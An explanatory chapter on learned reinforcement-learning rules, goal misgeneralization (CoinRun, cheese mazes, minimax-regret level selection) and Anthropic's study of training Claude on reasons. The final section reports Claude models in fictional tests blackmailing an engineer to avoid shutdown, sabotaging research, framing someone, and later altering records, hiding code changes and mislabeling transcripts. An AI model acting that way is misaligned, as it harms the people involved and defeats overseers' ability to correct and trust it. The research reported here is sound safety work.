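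The researchers learned one rule, Disco57, from 57 Atari games. For another, Disco103, they added the 16 Procgen games and DMLab-30, a set of 30 three-dimensional tasks. They then used both rules to train new agents. *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the *Nature* paper, gives these results:

| Benchmark | Disco57 | Disco103 |
|---|---|---|
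| Atari | 13.86, above earlier hand-written rules (used in training) | About the same (used in training) |
| Procgen | Above published methods (held out) | Better than Disco57 (used in training) |
| Crafter, the survival game that Craftax extends | Competitive (held out) | Human level (held out) |
| NetHack, a dungeon game | Third place on a 2021 competition's leaderboard (held out) | Better than Disco57 (held out) |
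| Sokoban | Below Disco103 (held out) | Close to MuZero, a leading planning program (held out) |

The Atari figure is the average of the middle half of the scores, scaled so that random play is 0 and human play is 1. Third place in NetHack is impressive because the agent had no extra rewards or subtasks designed for the game.

The 46 additional environments left Atari scores roughly unchanged and improved every other result. The gain on Procgen is weak evidence of transfer, since Disco103 had trained on those games. Crafter, NetHack and Sokoban were new to both rules, so the gains there are better evidence that variety helps. But Disco103 also took nearly twice as much computing to train. It used 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips for 60 hours, while Disco57 used 1,024 cores for 64 hours. The computing per environment was almost the same, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of variety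 from the benefit of more total experience.

### A general rule and a general agent

These results from Oh, Kemaev and colleagues support the claim that one learning rule can train good agents in many environments, not that DeepMind had built a broadly capable agent. An agent that learns Sokoban with Disco103 starts with no knowledge of Sokoban, and after training it can't play NetHack. Dreamer's fixed settings are general in the same sense.

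Average return, J(π), evaluates the same policy π on every level, so the policy has to cope with all of them, whereas the outer objective for a learned rule evaluates a separately trained θ_N in each environment. The outer objective therefore does not reward an agent for keeping an old skill or using it in a new game.

The Disco103 rule might well help a designer train one agent on a mixture of environments, but its own training did not include the problems this can cause, such as the agent forgetting one game while learning another. To find a rule suited to mixtures, the outer loop would have to train each agent on several environments and score it on all of them, preferably along with some it had not trained on.

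### Disco103 in other hands

Since DeepMind released the Disco103 rule, researchers have tried it in settings unlike those of the original experiments. *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026) also repeated the discovery procedure on a small scale, replacing human-designed games with 16 games whose rules and rewards came from random neural networks. Each game had four actions and lasted 128 steps. The agent earned reward partly for following a hidden random strategy and partly for reaching states that another random network scored highly.

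The resulting rule trained better agents than an untrained rule did in all 26 games Gaspard tested, including four held-out random games and six made by people. The table shows average returns on the six human-made games after four million steps, with five agents per method. The Atari agents read the console's memory instead of the screen.

| Task | Untrained rule | GREMLIN | Disco103 | DQN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
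| Acrobot | −499 | −227 | −97 | −82 |
| Lunar Lander | −185 | 47 | 94 | 188 |
| Breakout | 1.4 | 3.5 | 1.6 | 9.2 |
| Space Invaders | 150 | 178 | 220 | 297 |
| Qbert | 161 | 282 | 874 | 409 |
| Seaquest | 75 | 189 | 441 | 389 |

A rule can evidently learn something useful even from random games, but GREMLIN never beat DQN on the human-designed tasks. It was also trained on less than 1% of the experience used for Disco57, and Gaspard ran the discovery only once. GREMLIN may have done poorly on Acrobot because the random games gave some reward at every step, while an Acrobot agent has to swing back and forth to build momentum before it can reach its goal.

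Disco103 lost to DQN on four of the six tasks. This doesn't contradict the *Nature* results, because DeepMind had developed the rule with larger agents that learned from images for at least 20 million steps. But it suggests that a designer with a small network and a short training run shouldn't assume Disco103 will beat a much older algorithm.

Disco103 came from single-agent environments, which creates another difficulty when an agent's partner is also learning. In *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation*, Luo and Li (2026) compared Disco103 with MAPPO, a version of PPO for teams. In a short navigation experiment, training with Disco103 raised a team's return by 1.07. But when they paired the trained agent with its partner's original, untrained version, the return was 0.12 lower than before training, so the agent's own skill had not improved. In a cooking game, Disco103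 agents did better with unfamiliar partners, averaging 9.96 compared with 2.99 for MAPPO agents, which had learned habits that worked mainly with their own partners.

### The cost of a rule and the difficulty of reading it

Discovering a rule takes a lot of computation, but designers need to do it only once and can then use the rule for any number of agents. Disco57 reached its best form after about 600 million steps per Atari game, roughly as much experience as three ordinary training runs. Jackson and colleagues trained a rule on grid worlds in only three hours on one graphics processor, so a university laboratory can run small experiments.

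Disco103 is small for a neural network, but nobody can inspect it the way they can inspect DQNReg. It has 754,778 parameters, according to *disco-103*, a version by Asystemoffields for another software library. Translating a learned rule into a formula might make it easier to understand. But Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025) found in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* that this works poorly for rules that have memory or many inputs, and Disco103 has both.

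Researchers can still learn about such a rule by interfering with it. Disco103 has a memory that lasts throughout an agent's training, and *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (Luo, 2026) tested the effect of repeatedly resetting it to zero. In Catch, a simple game of catching a falling ball, agents trained with the intact rule did well when the rewards were multiplied by anything from 0.001 to 1,000. With the memory reset, they did well only with multipliers from 1 to 1,000. The rule had apparently learned to use its memory to adjust to small rewards, which PopArt does with explicit formulas. In a simplified version of Breakout, resetting the memory didn't narrow the range, so this explanation may apply only to some games.

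Luo also reversed the controls in Catch partway through training. Disco103 recovered no better than DQN when both methods stored the same amount of past experience. It had recovered much better when DQN stored more, but DQN was then training on more outdated attempts, which would have slowed its recovery whatever loss function it used.

Language models can search for rules that people can read, because they can write a loss as code. Goldie and colleagues found in 2025 that this takes few trials if the model starts from a good algorithm. *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist* (2026) applies the approach to the algorithms that train language models. Readable code can still be too specialized. In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (2026), Goldie, Wang and colleagues had language-model agents develop algorithms on some problems, then tested the algorithms on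 unseen problems, where they often did worse. When the researchers tuned the agents' prompts over a larger number of generated tasks, the agents developed better algorithms, even in areas of machine learning that the tuning had left out.

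## When the reward is right but the agent learns a different goal

An agent can train on a correct reward with a suitable loss function and still learn the wrong goal. In the corridor whose door was always at the right end, an agent could learn to go right instead of looking for the door. If the door moves, that agent will still walk to the right end, where there is only a wall.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the first experimental demonstrations of this failure. What the agent does in a new setting, and how much reward it gets there, separates goal misgeneralization from two other failures:

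| Failure | Does the agent act capably? | Does it earn much reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty reward | Yes | Yes, for behavior nobody wanted |
| Goal misgeneralization | Yes | No |
| Incompetence | No | No |

The boat that circled for targets scored very well on a faulty reward. An agent that has learned the wrong goal scores badly on the reward that trained it. An incompetent agent also scores badly, but it doesn't achieve any other goal either. In slides about the work, Langosco and colleagues illustrate incompetence with a game whose images have the wrong contrast, so the agent can no longer play properly.

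Making an agent more capable may not correct a wrong goal. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a learned model of how the world works and a learned estimate of how much reward each outcome would bring. Improving the world model makes the agent's plans more effective, but if the reward estimate is wrong, the agent reaches the wrong outcome more reliably.

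### Running past the coin

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, the platform game in which the coin is always at the far right. After training, they put the coin in random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided enemies and obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

The agent might have learned to move right, or to go to the wall at the end. To find out which, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran through it all 114 times that it got there. But the part of the network that predicts returns predicted the highest returns just before the wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to its predictions. Two parts of the same agent had apparently learned different wrong goals. Researchers therefore can't rely on an agent's predictions of return to find out what goal it will pursue.

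Putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the failure.

A little variation isn't always enough to teach an agent the intended goal. Researchers trained an agent to find cheese in the upper right corner of a maze, then let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner. The agent kept using the location as a guide until the region was quite large.

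In another game, the agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. When the researchers reversed the proportions, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the corner of the screen that showed its own inventory. Keys probably became a proxy goal because the agent came across them sooner and more often than it earned a reward.

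"Acting capably" is a judgment, and Langosco and colleagues tried to make it precise. They compare two explanations of the agent's recorded behavior τ. One is that the agent is pursuing some reward, and the other is that it follows some fixed rule without a goal. An agent misgeneralizes its goal if its reward is low and

$$p_{\text{goal}}(\tau) > p_{\text{rule}}(\tau)$$

on average, where each side is the probability of the behavior under one explanation. In a small grid world, this test gave a probability of 99.99% that an agent walking to the goal's old position was pursuing a goal. For an agent that had memorized a route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the probability was about 7%. The researchers concede that the calculation quickly becomes impossible in larger environments, where people still have to judge by watching.

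### Levels that separate two goals

Moving the coin in 2% of levels worked because "move right" fails on those levels. A designer who doesn't know which proxy goal an agent might learn can't add such levels on purpose. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) studies how common these levels need to be and whether a training program can find them by itself.

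Let V_ℓ(π) be the return of policy π on level ℓ under the intended reward, and Ṽ_ℓ(π) its return under a proxy. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that maximizes Ṽ_ℓ also maximizes V_ℓ. Training on such a level never discourages an agent from pursuing the proxy as well as possible. A level is C-distinguishing if some policy that maximizes the proxy has an intended return more than C below the best:

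$$\max_{\pi'} V_\ell(\pi') - V_\ell(\pi) > C \quad \text{for some } \pi \in \arg\max_{\pi''} \tilde V_\ell(\pi'')$$

The left side is the policy's regret. In the main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese, and the proxy is "go to the top left corner". A level is non-distinguishing if the cheese is in that corner, and distinguishing if the cheese is elsewhere and reachable, because a policy can then satisfy the proxy perfectly by sitting in the corner without reaching the cheese.

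Suppose a share α of the training levels is C-distinguishing and the rest are non-distinguishing. After training, this share rises to β. All returns lie between 0 and 1.

Real training stops short of the optimum, so the first theorem assumes only that it finds a policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, one of the policies it could find is optimal for the proxy on every level, and after the shift that policy's average return is more than βC below the best. This is because a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere loses nothing on non-distinguishing levels and at most 1 on each distinguishing level, so its average loss in training is at most α. After the shift, it loses more than C on a share β of the levels.

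Suppose reaching the cheese earns a reward of 1, and the cheese is in the corner in 99% of training levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner averages 0.99, while one that looks for the cheese averages 1. If the cheese is later elsewhere in 95% of levels, the first mouse's average falls to 0.05 and the second's stays at 1. The theorem shows only that this can happen. A network may still learn the right goal if cheese is easier for it to learn than corners.

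The second theorem is about minimax regret. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the smallest that any policy could have, then its average return is within ε of the best on every distribution over the same levels:

$$\max_\ell \text{Regret}_\ell(\pi) \le \min_{\pi'} \max_\ell \text{Regret}_\ell(\pi') + \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; J_D(\pi) \ge \max_{\pi'} J_D(\pi') - \varepsilon \;\text{ for all } D$$

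J_D is the average return over levels drawn from D. The proof assumes that the policy can observe everything about its level. Some policy is then optimal on every level, so the lowest achievable worst-case regret is zero, and a policy that meets the condition has regret of at most ε on every level. Its average regret under any distribution D is therefore also at most ε. The mouse in the corner has a regret of 1 on some levels, so the condition rules it out however rare those levels are. Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that a policy within ε of the best on every distribution must meet the minimax regret condition.

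The comparison is somewhat unfair to average return, because the same ε is a stricter requirement in the second theorem. Getting within 0.01 of the best return on every level is much harder than getting within 0.01 of the best average. In a sense, the second theorem moves the difficulty from the objective to training, which has to reach the harder target.

Its assumptions matter too:

- If the agent can't observe the whole level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the guarantee weakens. Beukman and colleagues' refinement of minimax regret can deal with this.
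- The training program must be able to produce distinguishing levels. If none is available before the agent goes to work, no choice of objective helps.
- The reward must be correct on those levels, including rare ones that the designer may never have considered.

The last assumption links this failure to the previous one. Suppose the agent in the corridor is rewarded for reaching anything brown, and a few levels contain a brown crate as well as the door. An agent that walks past a nearby crate to a distant door has regret under this faulty reward. A program that selects levels for high regret would choose these levels and train the agent to prefer crates. Choosing levels by regret can therefore amplify a mistake in the reward as well as a correct signal. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that later methods could treat the reward as uncertain in rare levels.

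### Finding the telling levels by regret

Methods that choose levels by regret were meant to speed up learning, but they can also expose a proxy goal. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner has almost no regret when the cheese is there, so the program rarely replays those levels. When the cheese is elsewhere, the mouse's regret is close to 1, and the program keeps the level for practice without needing any information about corners or proxies. These levels stay near the top of the replay list as long as the mouse ignores the cheese.

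Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three mazes, each on a 13-by-13 grid. The first was the cheese-in-the-corner maze. In the second, the cheese usually lay on a dish, and the proxy goal was to go to the dish. The third was a version of the keys-and-chests game, with three keys and ten chests on most training levels and ten keys and three chests on the distinguishing levels. The researchers varied the share of distinguishing levels in training from one in 100,000 to one in ten, then tested the agents on both kinds of level.

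With random sampling, agents in the corner and key environments learned the intended goal only when about 10% of training levels were distinguishing ones. In the dish environment, about 1% was enough. Below these shares, the agents still did well on ordinary levels and went to the corner or the dish on the distinguishing ones, so they were competent but had learned a different goal. The 2% that worked in CoinRun is therefore not a general rule.

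Methods that choose levels by regret often needed fewer distinguishing levels. In the corner environment, agents trained with any of these methods learned the right goal when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did with less. The researchers compared prioritized level replay with ACCEL, which also edits the levels it keeps, and tried two ways of estimating the best achievable return on a level. One used the highest return the agent had got there, and the other used a program written for each environment to calculate the true maximum. ACCEL with the true maximum was robust in all three environments, even when only one level in 100,000 was distinguishing.

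Given that share and the researchers' settings, replay would draw roughly three million random levels in a run of 200 million training steps, and only about 30 of them would be distinguishing. ACCEL can make many slightly different copies of each distinguishing level, which presumably explains most of its advantage.

But ACCEL did worse than random sampling in the key environment when it used the highest return so far to estimate regret. An agent is unlikely to stumble on a high return on levels with ten keys and three chests, so the estimates of the best return and of regret both stay too low. The program then selects other levels, and ACCEL fills the buffer with edited copies of them. Designers of complicated environments can rarely calculate the true maximum return, so this failure is more relevant to practice than ACCEL's best results.

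The regret-based methods also used about twice as much computing time in the comparison, because they require playing extra levels just to score them. The extra time probably doesn't explain their advantage, because much longer training with random sampling made agents only slightly more robust in the dish environment. That environment was also designed to encourage the agent to learn the proxy, with the dish's position included six times in the agent's observation and the cheese's position included once.

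In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits could move walls but could not turn an ordinary level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere, ACCEL found distinguishing levels even if the original generator produced none. This is less impressive than it sounds, since a designer who can write that edit could also have written a generator that puts the cheese anywhere. But it still suggests that designers who don't know which regularity an agent will learn should have the generator or the edits vary as much as possible, including things that seem irrelevant, and use regret to choose which variations the agent trains on.

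The researchers tested agents on 122 copies of one maze that differed only in where the cheese was. Some agents that did well overall failed when the cheese was in particular positions.

### Predicting which goal an agent will learn

Using regret, we can find proxy goals only one failure at a time. It would be better to know in advance which goal a given course of training produces. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross. Their main analysis covers 108 agents, 12 trained on one goal and 96 trained on a second goal after the first.

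Each agent then played in 276 test environments, one for every pair of 24 objects, some with colors or shapes it had never seen. The researchers recorded which object the agent reached first in each of 100 mazes per pair. Training had not determined these choices, so they could have been erratic.

The agents' preferences were fairly consistent. For each agent, the researchers scored each object so that a bigger difference between two scores meant a stronger preference. Scores fitted to three quarters of an agent's choices predicted the preferred object in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. This figure covers a larger set of about 298 agents, some of which trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. Measuring consistency this way doesn't require knowing anything about how the agent trained.

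Shape usually mattered more than color. Crosses had the strongest influence and black the weakest, perhaps because the walls were black too. But this depended on the particular features. An agent trained on a red cross preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond preferred red objects to diamonds. Langosco and colleagues had found that color mattered more in one of their mazes, where an agent trained to reach a yellow line chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. A designer can't assume that an agent will notice the same feature a person would.

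Early goals also persisted. Agents trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross kept a strong preference for blue things and for diamonds. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and taught it less about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on one red object and then on a red cross came to value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross.

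### A small model of a changing goal

To predict preferences from the training history, Brown and Young replace the agent's 4.8 million parameters with a list w of ten numbers. An object x has a list of features φ_x, with a 1 for its color, a 1 for its shape and 0 elsewhere. Its value to the agent, and the probability that the agent goes to x when the other object is y, are

$$v_x = \phi_x \cdot S w, \qquad P(x) = \frac{e^{v_x}}{e^{v_x} + e^{v_y} + 1}$$

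The 1 in the denominator stands for reaching neither. The matrix S describes how strongly each feature affects learning and how far the network confuses one feature with another. Training on a goal g, if it runs to completion with no other object present, changes w to

$$w + \frac{1/\tau - v_g}{\lVert S^{\top}\phi_g \rVert^2}\; S^{\top}\phi_g$$

This is the smallest change to w that raises the goal's value to 1/τ. The constant τ reflects how imperfectly agents pursue their goals. The researchers fitted S, τ and a starting value, 57 numbers in all, to the behavior of all 298 agents together.

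With their fitted S and τ, and with w starting at zero for simplicity, the formula gives these values:

| Object | After red cross only | After blue diamond, then red cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 1.43 | 1.43 |
| Blue cross | 0.90 | 1.68 |
| Red diamond | 0.42 | 1.05 |
| Blue diamond | −0.12 | 1.30 |

The blue diamond keeps most of its value while the agent trains on the red cross in the second stage, because the two share no feature. In a maze with both, the model predicts that the agent goes to the cross 47% of the time and the diamond 41%. It also predicts that the agent will prefer a blue cross, which was never a goal, to either of the goals it was trained on, because a blue cross has the color of the first goal and the shape of the second.

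The formula also explains why a shared feature inhibits learning. After training on a red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.60. The second stage has to add only 0.83 instead of 1.43, so crosses gain less.

The model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of clear-cut pairs, or 79.03% when the calculation excluded attempts that reached neither object. A version that used only the last goal scored 77.28% on the first measure, which is good evidence that earlier training matters. A version that left out the order of the stages scored 87.10%, so either order has a small effect overall or the model doesn't capture it well. The model also predicted the preferences of two-stage agents fairly well after the researchers fitted it only to agents with one goal.

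These results come from one kind of network, one training algorithm and small mazes, with a single run for each training history. Goals in real work also don't divide neatly into a color and a shape. Still, the results give designers a reason to doubt that a final stage of training with the right goal will erase whatever an agent learned to pursue earlier.

### Training Claude on reasons

Companies train language models in several stages too, and earlier stages can change what a model learns in later ones. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that two models with identical fine-tuning could adopt different values, depending on which documents about their intended behavior they had trained on beforehand.

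It is harder to tell which of the three failures has occurred in a language model. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* mentions a conjecture that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, gave competent answers to questions about committing crimes because it had learned the wrong goal, not because its reward was faulty. Checking this would require knowing what reward those answers would have earned in training, since a high reward would mean that the reward was at fault.

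Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated a case of this kind at Anthropic, in which Claude 4 models sometimes took seriously harmful actions in fictional tests. In one test, the model reads a company's email, learns that an engineer is about to shut it down, and finds evidence of the engineer's affair. Some models responded with blackmail. The researchers considered whether training had accidentally rewarded such behavior, but concluded that the main cause was that nearly all the safety training had consisted of chat, so it had not taught the models how to behave when they worked as agents with tools. In that setting, the models fell back on what they had learned from ordinary text, including science fiction about dangerous AI.

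The obvious remedy was to train on similar dilemmas. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. Training data is measured in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

| Training data | Misbehavior |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with the model behaving well (30 million tokens) | 15% |
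| The same, with the model also explaining its values (30 million) | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind (85 million) | About 1% |
| Advice to people facing dilemmas (3 million) | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewriting step | 19% |

Training on examples of good behavior alone helped little, even though the examples closely resembled the tests. Examples that included good reasons helped much more. Conversations in which the model advised a person facing a dilemma worked as well as the largest set of dilemmas and used a small fraction of the text, even though the model didn't face the dilemma itself.

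The difference was clearer in a separate audit that covered many other situations. Training on dilemmas like the tests did not reduce misbehavior there, while the model trained on advice misbehaved least overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had trained on such dilemmas, almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. Developers who train on a test therefore also lose a way to detect the problem without having solved it.

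The quality of the answers seems to matter at least as much for transfer as the kind of situation, so the unfamiliarity of the training material is not the whole explanation. The advice data was almost useless without the rewriting step, in which Claude revised each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why.

Training models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well also worked, though few of these texts had anything to do with blackmail. In one experiment, this cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning. The models also did better on questions about their values, which suggests they had learned more than how to recite the text. But they gave different answers when asked what they thought and what Claude thought, so what they learned had not fully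 carried over to their own behavior.

One experiment changed only the environments. The researchers took chat environments with harmful requests, added descriptions of tools, and made the background instructions more varied. Although the tools were never useful and the requests stayed the same, mixing in these versions made scores on the agent tests improve faster during reinforcement learning. The effect was small, but the change is easy to make. Varying the harness around an agent improves skill in a similar way, while the benefit here was to good conduct.

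These experiments used older Claude models, and nobody can identify the goal behind the blackmail as confidently as the CoinRun agent's goal of moving right. Kutasov and colleagues don't claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat in environments that reward cheating. A later post on Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reports substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, but also concerning behavior in other simulated settings, including agents that altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript.
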